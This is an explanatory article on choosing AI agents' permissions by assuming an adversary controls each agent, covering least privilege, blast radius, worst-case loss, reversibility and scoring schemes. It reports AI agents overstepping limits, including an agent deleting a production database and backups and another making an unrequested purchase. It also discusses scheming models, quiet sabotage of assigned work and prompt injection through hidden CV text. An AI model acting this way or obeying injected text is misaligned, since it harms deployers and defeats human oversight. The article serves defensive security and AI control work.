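# Granting AI agents permissions on the assumption that each will be used adversarially

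## Agents, permissions and worst-case loss

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through other software, such as by searching a mailbox, editing code, running a program or paying an invoice. Its permissions determine which of these things it can do, and the people who deploy it have to choose them before they know how it will behave. One approach is to assume that an adversary will make all the agent's decisions, and to grant only permissions that keep the possible damage under a limit set in advance. The method comes from computer security, where engineers have long planned this way for programs they cannot be sure are safe. It is also relevant to AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

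### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly on a user's behalf. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model, usually a large language model, responds with text that can include a tool call, which is the name of an operation with its arguments, such as a mail search over certain dates. Software around the model reads the call and executes it, presenting a credential (a token, key or password that the mail server accepts as proof of someone's rights). The reply is added to the model's context, the text it works from, and the model either proposes another call or ends the task. For example, an agent asked to summarize recent emails about an event and save the summary would search the mail, retrieve a few messages and write a file to the local disk.

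The model only emits text, and another program uses a credential to act on that text in the mailbox. This allows for an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that every action must pass through and that can refuse it. Training a model to refuse is a weaker protection because the model refuses only with some probability. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a check that stops 99% of forbidden requests, which lets an attacker search for the 1% that get through. Barring bugs, a mail server that rejects every delete request from a read-only credential leaves no such requests to find.

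That definition depends heavily on the words "every action". A filter on the mail tool is not an enforcement point if the agent can also open a command line and reach the mail server from there. Enforcement points are hard to place for agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, because a rule about clicks means very little. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss one research system that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce.

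### A coding assistant with one token

An example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates the remaining terms. A programmer keeps code on GitHub, a hosting service that stores each project in a repository. The programmer maintains one public repository, A, owns 48 private ones, and contributes to D, a public repository run by others. The programmer asks a coding assistant, which connects to GitHub through a tool server, to summarise the open issues in D. These issues are bug reports and requests that members of the public post there.

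If the programmer signs the assistant in with GitHub's older, broad kind of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the programmer can access. If every tool applied to every repository, that would be about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. The task needs two, because it uses two read-only tools in one repository.

A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, so "read the issues in D" is one permission and "write code in A" is another. The token is a credential that lets its holder exercise many permissions. People tend to hand over whole credentials, so an assistant whose task needs only two permissions gets all the others as well.

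Permissions differ from affordances, which are the resources and opportunities in an agent's environment that it could use to affect the world. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on how people could lose control of AI systems, illustrates the difference with a social media site. An agent may be able to open and read the site but have no permission to post. It may also have permission to post but no connection to the site, so it can't use the permission until someone connects it. The *Playbook* advises deployers to consider every action an affordance could enable and the consequences, then use permissions to narrow the affordance. The coding assistant's affordances include the tool server, the network connection and any command line on the machine where it runs.

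A session is the period during which an agent keeps the same working context and memory. Withdrawing a permission does not remove what the agent has already read with it. If the assistant opens a private file at noon and the programmer cancels the token at 12:05, the file's text is still in the context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore consider a session over only when the system discards the agent's context.

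Effective authority is everything an agent can cause to happen, directly or indirectly, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro use two programs, Alice and Bob, to show how it can exceed permission. Alice has permission to read a system file and to send messages to Bob, who has no permission to read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read it anyway. The coding assistant may likewise have authority beyond its own permissions through any program that will act on its requests.

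A permission can also allow less than it appears to. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) separates parties that can bring about a protected change alone from parties that also need someone else's decision. If the assistant can propose a change to D but only D's maintainer can accept it, the assistant cannot alter D's code by itself. Usage in this literature is not settled. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reserves "effective authority" for what policy currently allows, which is close to the opposite sense.

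An agent's blast radius is the systems, data and people that misuse of its authority can affect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, says it depends on credentials, network routes and services that will act for the agent, and notes that a warning in the agent's instructions removes none of these. Jarmak's main example is a practitioner's own account, from spring 2026, of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, because the same credentials could delete both stores, even though an architecture diagram would have shown them as separate.

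Some papers quantify blast radius, but in different ways. *Bounded Agents* (2026) has a system's operators assign each resource a score between 0 and 1. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) measures the greatest distance between any two actions available to an agent. In its worked example, one agent's effective radius is four times its direct radius. Scores from different papers are not comparable, and neither of these measures the amount of loss.

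### Least privilege and what it leaves out

The classic rule for choosing permissions is least privilege, which means that a program or user should hold only the privileges the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule in 1975, mainly to limit the damage that an accident or error can do.

Organisations have mostly applied the rule loosely. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) recounts that firms granted access by role because nobody could reset an employee's access before each task. An agent's task, however, arrives as text, so software can read it and work out a permission set when assigning the task. The paper's evaluation found this feasible. The right set can change within minutes. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 of a project, which needs to reach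 that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes such changes in its statement of the rule, which says that an agent's scope adjusts as the task evolves.

Current practice falls far short of granting only the permissions needed. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud identities used 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

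The access a job requires also depends on the design of its tools. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways of copying a file on a Unix system, both with the same result. In the usual one, the copying program receives two file names and looks them up itself. Because the user might name any file, the program needs all of the user's authority over files. In the other, the command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs access to nothing else. Miller and Shapiro add that it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's rule means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. If the only token available to the coding assistant covers all 50 repositories, then the least access that lets it do its job is access to all 50.

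A harder problem remains even when the tools are as fine-grained as possible. Least privilege limits a grant to what the task needs, however much harm that grant allows. An agent whose task is to clear out old backups needs permission to delete backups. Granting only that permission satisfies the rule, but its misuse could leave a company with nothing to restore from. Similarly, if the programmer asks the coding assistant to repair a failing build in A, the assistant has to write code in a public repository, and other people may install that code. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* rightly observes that nobody can misuse a credential the system never issued, however capable the agent, but the credential the task needs can still be misused.

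Least privilege can also be too strict. An agent doesn't need to read the code in A to summarize D's issues, so the rule would remove that permission, even though anyone on the internet can already read A.

### The largest loss a set of permissions allows

The worst-case loss L(S) of a set of permissions S is the largest loss that an agent holding S could cause through any sequence of actions open to it.

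The parts of the definition appear in *Owner-Harm* (2026), which models an agent as a language model, a set of tools, an environment with its possible states, and a policy by which the agent picks its actions. A sequence of actions carries the environment from a starting state to some end state. Attach a loss to each end state, in money or another unit, and then

L(S) = the maximum of loss(a), over every action sequence a that S leaves open.

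L(S) does not depend on the agent's policy, because the policy describes what the agent is inclined to do and the maximum is taken over everything it could do, including sequences of actions no one has seen it attempt. A better-behaved model with the same permissions in the same surroundings has the same L(S). Changes in the surroundings can raise L(S) even when no permission changes. For example, the programmer's token becomes more dangerous when a colleague saves a customer database's password in one of the private repositories. "Open to" must also cover effective authority, because a calculation based only on the written permissions will be too low wherever another program will act for the agent.

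Adding a permission can raise L(S) or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. Suppose the assistant can read D's issues and the programmer now lets it read A's code too. The assistant can still do everything it could do before, so the list of possible sequences keeps all its old entries, and its worst entry is at least as bad as before. Here L(S) stays the same because A is public. If the programmer had added the 48 private repositories, L(S) could have risen steeply. The increase can exceed the loss that the new permission would allow alone, because some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination with others. *Bounded Agents* proves a related result, that the maximal blast radius never grows along a chain of agents in which each passes on a narrower scope and a smaller remaining allowance than its own.

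The argument assumes that everything else stays fixed. If a new permission comes with a human approval step on the old ones, the permission allows some new sequences of actions while the approval step blocks others. The worst-case loss may well fall, but only because of the approval step.

This one-way behaviour is useful because exact calculation is usually infeasible. An agent that can run arbitrary commands has more possible behaviours than anyone can enumerate, and *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) notes that its exact reach is not computable. The paper instead uses the scope of the most authority the agent could ever receive, which is available at the time of the grant and can be found without studying the agent's behaviour. This overstates the agent's reach, but safely, because a loss that is tolerable for the larger set is tolerable for every smaller set inside it.

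Expected loss is the more familiar measure of risk. It weights each outcome by its probability, and it can rank permissions the other way round. Take two permissions the coding assistant might hold, with invented figures, and suppose that each task ends either without loss or with the largest loss possible.

| Permission | Largest loss | Chance per task | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
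| Comment on issues in D | $500 | 1 in 100 | $5 |
| Write code in A | $400,000 | 1 in 200,000 | $2 |

Writing code in A is a smaller risk than the comments by expected loss, but 800 times larger by worst-case loss. A deployer who limits worst-case loss to $10,000 would therefore allow the comments and refuse the code. The measures differ because only expected loss depends on the probabilities in the third column. The 1 in 200,000 estimate is based on how the assistant ordinarily behaves. If it is too low by a factor of 1,000, the expected loss of writing code is $2,000 a task. If an adversary is choosing the actions, the estimate doesn't apply. The worst-case loss is $400,000 in each case.

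*AgentCrypt* (2025) applies the adversarial assumption to each word a model produces. Language models choose each piece of text partly at random, and the paper's security analysis gives an adversary complete control over that randomness, so any output the model could produce counts, however improbable. The paper calls this a sharp departure from the usual work on model safety, which tests models against collections of common hostile prompts. Scores from these tests can inform the third column of the table but cannot change the second.

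Expected loss is still worth knowing, because two permissions with the same worst case may differ greatly in how often they go wrong in ordinary use, and L(S) does not measure that. But some safeguards improve only the expected figure. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* examines agents that gain wider authority as evidence about them accumulates. Requiring such evidence can reduce expected exposure and the damage from honest mistakes. If the agent can produce all the evidence itself, however, an adversary can produce it too, and the worst-case bound does not change. A gate that also requires a person's countersignature can withhold the authority until that person signs.

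## Why plan as if the agent were hostile

Most AI agents do roughly what their users ask most of the time. The reason to plan as if an adversary made their decisions is that their authority can still cause harm through prompt injection, a stolen credential, a compromised tool, a misaligned model or plain error. Only one of these, misalignment, requires a model with bad aims. These causes also differ in what the adversary knows, how long the misuse lasts and whether copies of the same model would act together.

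### Four sources of misuse

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV, and the model does. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything that came before. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

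An attacker who plants instructions in text the agent will read needs no account on the system and may know little about it. They write the text in advance, guess at the agent's tools and may need several attempts. An instruction works for as long as it stays in the agent's context, so its effect usually ends with the session, unless the agent saves it to a memory file or a later session reads the same page. Copies of the model can act alike without communicating, because every agent that reads a page containing the instruction receives the same one.

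Someone who steals an agent's credentials can act under its identity without using the model, so the model's training doesn't restrain them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), produced by six government agencies, warns that attackers can steal keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly. An attacker can do similar damage through a compromised tool. In one of the paper's scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments.

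Someone who steals an agent's credential can take time to learn what it reaches, and keeps that access until the credential expires or someone cancels it. This threat doesn't depend on copies of the model coordinating, but it is worse when agents share credentials. If ten agents use one token, a thief who gets it from the least protected agent can do whatever any of the ten could.

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this scheming when the model does it covertly and strategically, and discusses how such a model might accumulate access while doing research inside an AI company. According to an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, such aims have two main origins: training might teach a model to hide a dangerous tendency instead of losing it, or someone might tamper with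 the training data so that the model behaves dangerously under certain conditions. Researchers have demonstrated both in experiments.

Such a model may know the organisation well, particularly if its developer trained it on internal code and documents. Its aims are part of the model, so they persist across sessions until the organisation stops using it. For the agents that Google DeepMind uses internally, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) assume in *GDM AI Control Roadmap* that all untrusted copies share one goal and do their best to coordinate, although each may have different information and access. They don't expect real models to be so hostile or so well coordinated, but consider it safer to overestimate the threat. They also say that fewer than 0.1% of employees are insider threats, whereas nearly all of a company's agents could be.

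An agent can cause harm by mistake, without any adversary. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe two cases. One AI system deleted an entire database after being told not to modify the code. Operator, an OpenAI agent, bought goods for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. Stix and colleagues expect such malfunctions might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment. Error may also be the most common cause of misbehavior in practice. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (2026), Google DeepMind reviewed about a million coding tasks and found that most suspicious events came from agents misreading a request or being too eager to complete it.

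Most errors fall well short of the worst outcome because nobody is aiming for it. But an error can recur until someone notices the cause. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so many agents can make the same mistake on the same day without coordinating.

Other classifications divide these risks differently. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency, covers hostile data, planted backdoors and uncompromised models that still cause harm. It sets aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as flaws in authentication. A list meant for choosing permissions should still include stolen credentials, because the thief gets the agent's permissions. The boundary between misalignment and error is unclear. The six agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's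 uptime and turns off security updates because they require restarts. A deployer doesn't have to decide whether this is misalignment or error, because withholding permission to change the update settings prevents the action in either case.

### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is a new form of the confused deputy problem, which is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave the problem its name and described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission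 to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some of its programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it, so can't direct the compiler's output there. Miller and Shapiro's safer way of copying files applies the same principle by giving the program opened files instead of names.

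An AI agent is in a similar position to the compiler. Its deployer gives it authority, while other people supply some of the text that determines how it uses that authority. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a software-update agent write access across the file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow both.

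Capabilities help less with a language model. A programmer could write the compiler so that debugging output always used the customer's capability, but a model decides which of its credentials to use based on everything in its context, including an attacker's text. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and treats the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. That is the agent's worst-case loss, and David C reaches this conclusion without assuming anything about the model's aims.

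David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A coding assistant reading the public issues in repository D could then do only what any member of the public can do, which is enough to summarise the issues.

### The untrusted model in AI control

AI control extends the same caution to the model itself. CSET distinguishes it from alignment, which is meant to keep agents from attempting harm, whereas control is meant to ensure that any attempt fails. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, coined the term "AI control" in December 2023. Phuong and colleagues call a model untrusted when they lack strong assurance of its alignment, even though it may be harmless, and they treat it and every agent that runs on it as an adversary.

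Developers test their models extensively before release, but good results are weak grounds for trusting a model with dangerous permissions. CSET compares testing to an employee background check, which is worth doing but doesn't replace other precautions. A deployed model may meet conditions that no test covered, and the six agencies warn that models may change their behaviour during an evaluation. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes control as an extension of zero trust, a principle of network security, and rejects the idea that passing tests earns a model lasting trust.

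*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a prohibited action. The proof uses an agent that simulates a computer program and takes the prohibited action only if the program finishes. A procedure that could judge every such agent could also determine whether any program finishes, which is known to be impossible. The theorem doesn't rule out verifying a particular, simple agent. It also concerns predicting what an agent will attempt, and an enforcement point can refuse every delete request without making that prediction.

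Much of AI control tries to detect bad intentions or bad actions in time to respond. Permissions can limit the harm an agent can do without having to detect either. CSET gives the example of an agent that can propose changes to a company's code but cannot make them permanent until a person has reviewed them. This restriction holds whatever the agent's reasons for proposing a change.

Phuong and colleagues want detection and response in addition to such limits, because agents, like employees, need deep access to internal systems to do their work. Google DeepMind (2026) also describes widening an agent's permissions step by step as it verifies the agent's behaviour, and compares this to a driving instructor with dual controls. This should expose many errors while the stakes are low, but a scheming model could behave well until it had the access it wanted. Each new permission therefore still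 needs its own worst-case estimate.

### Acting on factors outside the model

Apollo Research, which studies deception in advanced AI models, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* in November 2025. The paper turns the preference for outside limits into a procedure. Stix and colleagues think limiting dangerous capabilities would be ideal but is impractical for now. Researchers disagree about which capabilities and tendencies would let an AI system escape human control, which smaller skills make them up, and at what level each becomes dangerous. They also haven't agreed on how to account for several capabilities in combination. Deployers can't settle these questions, but they can already decide what a system has access to, such as an email account.

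The framework therefore covers deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context means a use and its setting. A system that transcribes archive documents for an army and one that helps aim its weapons share a setting, but a malfunction in the second could do far more harm. The deployer first decides whether the context is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research may be, and then looks for ways a failure could spread through connected systems.

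The deployer first asks whether the task needs each permission. If so, the deployer cuts the permission to the minimum the task needs and weighs its benefits against the resulting loss of human oversight. At both stages, the deployer should allow for the possibility that a future system will manipulate poorly informed staff into granting more permissions. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise at set intervals and whenever the risks change. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

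These steps provide much of the information needed to calculate L(S). The context determines how large the losses could be, and the review of affordances identifies actions that could cause them. But the framework sets no limit on the total loss, and its only rule for permissions is least privilege. Stix and colleagues also expect the framework to weaken over time. Restricted systems are less useful, so economic and strategic pressure to loosen the restrictions will grow. More capable systems may also persuade people to loosen them, or may find unforeseen ways around them.

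### Deriving limits from a model's errors

Considering every action an affordance could enable is a large task. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) suggests that defence and intelligence agencies can start from the mistakes a model makes. The agency first tests the model on questions that resemble its intended work. It then lists the affordances and permissions the model would need to act on its statistically significant wrong answers. Finally, it restricts those that a wrong answer requires and the correct answer does not.

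One invented question illustrates the method. An intelligence agency uses an AI assistant to handle classified records, and an analyst uploads 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Only some lines carry a classification mark. Another analyst, cleared only to the lower "secret" level, asks for a summary. The correct answer is to suggest a mark for each unmarked line, leave those lines out of the summary, and ask a human classifier to review the suggestions. Marking them all top secret would over-classify information, and marking them all unclassified or using them unmarked in the summary would risk disclosing it to someone without clearance.

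Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the assistant might hold and remove two that it does not need to produce the correct answer: editing the notes to add its suggested marks, and writing summaries that draw on unmarked lines. The assistant can still read the notes, suggest marks and summarise the lines that the analyst may see.

Pistillo and colleagues report no model results, and they acknowledge that the method has the usual faults of benchmarks, such as unrealistic questions and gaps in coverage. It also does not set a worst-case limit, because it starts from the mistakes a model happens to make. A permission that appears in no wrong answer stays in place, however much an adversary could do with it. In the example, the assistant keeps permission to read top-secret documents and to send summaries to analysts, so a hostile assistant could put secrets from the documents into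 the summaries.

Enforcement is also difficult. Pistillo and colleagues assume that it works, but software outside the model can't easily tell which lines a summary draws on. It would be more reliable to write the summary in a separate session that receives only the lines the analyst may see. The method is useful for finding permissions to remove early, but the agency would still need to examine the ones that remain.

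### If the model is probably benign

Phuong and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that current models were neither strategic nor egregiously misaligned. Incidents later that year, in which agents reached systems outside their tasks, make that judgement less certain. Someone who accepts it could reasonably ask why a deployer should withhold useful permissions to guard against an adversary that probably doesn't exist.

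The deployer needs the limit even if the model has good aims, because the model can still follow hidden instructions or misread a request, and someone can still steal its token. L(S) does not depend on who or what chooses the agent's actions, so a cap of $10,000 on it covers misalignment, hidden instructions, misread requests and stolen tokens alike. People can therefore agree on the cap even if they disagree about how likely misalignment is.

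One cap covers everything only if the deployer calculates it broadly enough. S has to include everything the token allows. If the programmer hides the write tools from the coding assistant and estimates the worst case from the read-only tools that remain, a thief who has the token can still write to every repository the token covers. A misaligned model could also spread its actions over months, and a cap on each session would not limit the total loss. If 200 copies each have a worst-case loss of $10,000 and act together, they could cause a loss of $2 million, or more if their permissions are dangerous in combination. The adversary's knowledge does not change the bound, because the maximum already assumes the most damaging choice at every step, and knowledge affects only how close a real attacker gets to it.

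The argument for a worst-case cap is weakest for accidents. They seldom do the most damage possible, so if they were the only danger, expected loss would usually be the better guide, and a worst-case cap could forbid much useful work for little benefit. But some accidents are about as bad as an attack. In Jarmak's example of the deleted database and backups, an adversary trying to destroy the company's data could hardly have done more damage.

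### Harm through permitted work

Restricting an agent's permissions cannot limit the harm it does through the work its deployer assigns. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) mentions that agents could quietly sabotage their assigned work. A coding assistant with permission to repair the failing build in repository A could write a sound repair or a subtly flawed one, and a permission check would allow both. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about email, where the same permission lets an agent summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links.

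Advice can do as much damage as code. An agent that can only read a company's accounts and reply to its finance director can still recommend a ruinous acquisition. Phuong and colleagues include flawed safety research among their main threats, since an AI company that relies on agents to study its models could misjudge whether those models are safe. An agent can also give bad advice without having bad aims. The six agencies warn that models produce plausible but false answers when they reach the limits of their knowledge.

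A deployer could try to count these losses in L(S), because effective authority includes what an agent causes indirectly. L(S) would then depend on how much other people rely on the agent's work. For widely installed code or a major business decision, it could exceed any limit the deployer would accept, and the deployer could not lower it without removing the permission the task requires.

Human review helps to the extent that reviewers can recognise a flaw, but CSET points out that people cannot check everything at a company running thousands of agents. Deployers can also limit how much depends on an agent's work at first, for example by installing new code on a few machines before the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the stricter course of using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

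## Estimating the harm one permission allows

To confine agents to low-risk tasks, or to keep L(S) under a cap, a deployer has to estimate how much harm each permission allows. This means finding the worst that an adversary holding the permission could do. Methods for doing this all need the same groundwork, but they express the result differently, as a class such as "read" or "write", a score between 0 and 1, or a sum of money.

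### The procedure

A deployer can make the estimate in six steps:

1. Name the operation and the resource. "Email" is too vague, but "send messages from the billing address to existing customers" is specific enough.
2. List the worst outcomes the operation could produce, whatever task the agent has.
3. Count the people, systems and records that each outcome would affect.
4. Work out what the organisation could undo and how long that would take.
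5. Allow for speed and repetition, by asking how often the agent could perform the operation before something outside its control stopped it.
6. Record the residual loss, which is the loss that remains after undoing, compensation and recovery, along with the assumptions behind it.

Suppose a company's agent sends payment reminders to 2,000 customers who each owe $1,500, and the company's mail server lets it send 200 messages an hour. The worst outcome on the list is a message telling customers to pay into a criminal's bank account. The agent could send that message to every customer in ten hours. If they all paid and no bank returned the money, the residual loss would be $3 million. That is the worst-case loss from this permission alone, unless the list omits something worse, such as an attachment that infects the customers' computers.

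*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a similar exercise for an agent that helps the company's staff respond to security incidents. The agent could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents, but it could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. The worst outcome the security team could come up with was that some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in an already restricted channel.

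An operation that is harmless when done once can cause harm when repeated. Shi and colleagues discuss the Doubao AI phone, whose built-in agent could tap the screen for its user. In December 2025, WeChat, Alipay and similar services reportedly froze the accounts of many users who had asked the agent to help them buy tickets or sale items. The agent tapped so fast that the services flagged them as bots.

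When counting repetitions, the deployer should rely only on limits that the agent can't influence, such as a cap in the mail server or the expiry date of a credential. Staff may not notice an attack early. Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. In that time, an agent sending 200 messages an hour could send more than 300,000. If the mail server allowed 20 messages a day and the agent's token expired after one day, the worst case in the billing example would fall from $3 million to $30,000.

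### What the organisation can undo

An undo command or a saved copy is not enough to make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is acting must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. They sort agents' tools into five classes on this basis:

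| Class | What recovery requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Show the changes staged in Git, a system that tracks versions of code |
| R1 | Restoring the recorded state | Commit a change in Git |
| R2 | A known further step, at a limited cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Create a database table |
| R3 | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Unstage changes in Git |
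| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Run any command that changes database rows |

Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message, because the recipients may already have read it.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of these recoveries and found that several depended on circumstances. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change but also erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept that work. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In another experiment, the usual command for undoing a Git commit restored the files but lost the record of a merge in progress. When a browser tab was closed and reopened, a draft in a plain text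 box survived in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while a draft in a richer editor disappeared in all three.

A deployer therefore needs to test recovery under the conditions in which the agent will work. Planning for an adversary also requires preventing the agent from damaging the means of recovery, such as the backups that the agent deleted in Jarmak's example.

*POLAR* (2026) scores each action by how reversible it is. An action with an exact inverse receives the full weight, w. An action that can only be compensated for by a later one scores w × (1 − loss), where "loss" is a weight for the kind of loss that remains. With w = 1 and a loss weight of 0.2, a compensated action scores 0.8. An action that permanently uses something up, or has effects outside the system, scores 0.

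The estimate shouldn't rest on reversibility alone. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. Reading a file is also R0, however secret the file, because it changes nothing.

### Ordered classes

The quickest estimate uses classes that a platform has already defined. Amazon's *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts the actions in Amazon Web Services (AWS) into List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. List actions show that an object exists, Read actions reveal its contents, and Tagging actions change only its labels. Write actions create, change or delete objects, and Permissions management actions control who has access. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles, from least access to most: Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin.

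Parkinson and colleagues suggest turning such classes into numbers by giving reading a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. "Administering" means changing settings or deciding who may do what. They state that the costs they derive from these illustrative weights are not estimates of loss. They use the costs to make an agent prefer less powerful permissions, and the weights would be good enough for that.

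The classes have serious gaps as estimates of harm. AWS puts creating and deleting a storage bucket in the same class, although deletion could destroy a company's records. Its top class leaves out network controls such as firewall rules, so an action that exposes a server to the internet would rank below one that changes a single user's access. GitHub requires the Admin role to display a sponsor button but only the Write role to publish a package, which thousands of people might install, so the suggested weights would give displaying the button three times the weight of publishing the package.

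Even GitHub's lowest role, Read, lets an agent open issues, comment on discussions and edit the wiki of a public repository. Parkinson and colleagues deliberately give reading a public file and reading a private one the same weight, and account for confidentiality elsewhere in their model.

Classes are still useful for sorting hundreds of permissions quickly. A deployer could individually examine every administrative permission, along with any lower permission that can delete data, publish something or reveal a secret. But a deployer can't calculate losses from the numbers 1, 3 and 9, because nine permissions to read public web pages don't allow as much harm as one permission to delete a repository.

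### A weighted score

Xabier Muruaga's *Bounded Agents*, from August 2026, combines three factors into one score for a resource r. Each factor runs from 0 to 1:

blast(r) = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope is the number of people and systems affected, scaled to fit the range. Irreversibility is the degree to which the organisation could not reverse the damage within its target recovery time. Sensitivity comes from the classification of the data. Muruaga gives illustrative scores for several resources, including external email and a production database, the live database on which a company's services run:

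| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.28 + 0.40 + 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.16 | 0.88 |

Email gets the maximum score for irreversibility because nobody can recall a sent message. The database scores higher overall because damage to it would affect the whole organisation and its data is more sensitive.

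The formula takes more into account than an access class does, but a weighted average can be too low when one factor is catastrophic. Suppose a record contains the address of a single protected witness. Disclosing it could get the witness killed, so irreversibility and sensitivity are both 1.0, but it affects few people, so its scope might be 0.1. The score is 0.04 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.64, below the score for ordinary external email. Multiplying the factors can lower the score further. Clinton describes "scope times severity" as a quick calculation of blast radius, and with the same figures it would give the witness's record 0.1.

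Shi and colleagues avoid this by taking the largest of three factors: confidentiality, irreversibility and scope. The witness's record then scores 1.0, but so does external email, because it is irreversible, while the production database scores only 0.9. With this method, one catastrophic factor is enough to give a permission a high score, but many permissions score at or near the top, and a regrettable email can score the same as a death. The method is therefore better for deciding which permissions need a closer look than for ranking them.

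Another difficulty is that blast(r) belongs to a resource, so every operation on that resource gets the same score. Reading one order in the production database scores 0.88, and so does deleting the whole database. *Bounded Agents* partly deals with this through a separate score for each action a, which determines whether a person must approve it:

I(a) = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × blast radius + w₃ × sensitivity

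Here the blast radius is that of the action, which operators set separately from blast(r). If I(a) exceeds a threshold, the enforcement point refuses the action unless it comes with a single-use approval for that exact action and its parameters. *Bounded Agents* leaves the weights and the threshold to each organisation. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, the two database operations might come out as follows:

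| Action | Irreversibility | Blast radius | Sensitivity | I(a) | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one order | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.30 | Not needed |
| Delete the database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 | Needed |

This score separates reading from deleting, but it covers only one action at a time. An agent could read a million orders, one by one, without reaching the threshold, so *Bounded Agents* also counts actions against a cumulative budget. A deployer also can't compare a score of 0.88 with a cap in dollars, because the score doesn't show whether misuse of the database could cost the company $100,000 or $100 million.

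### Residual loss in money

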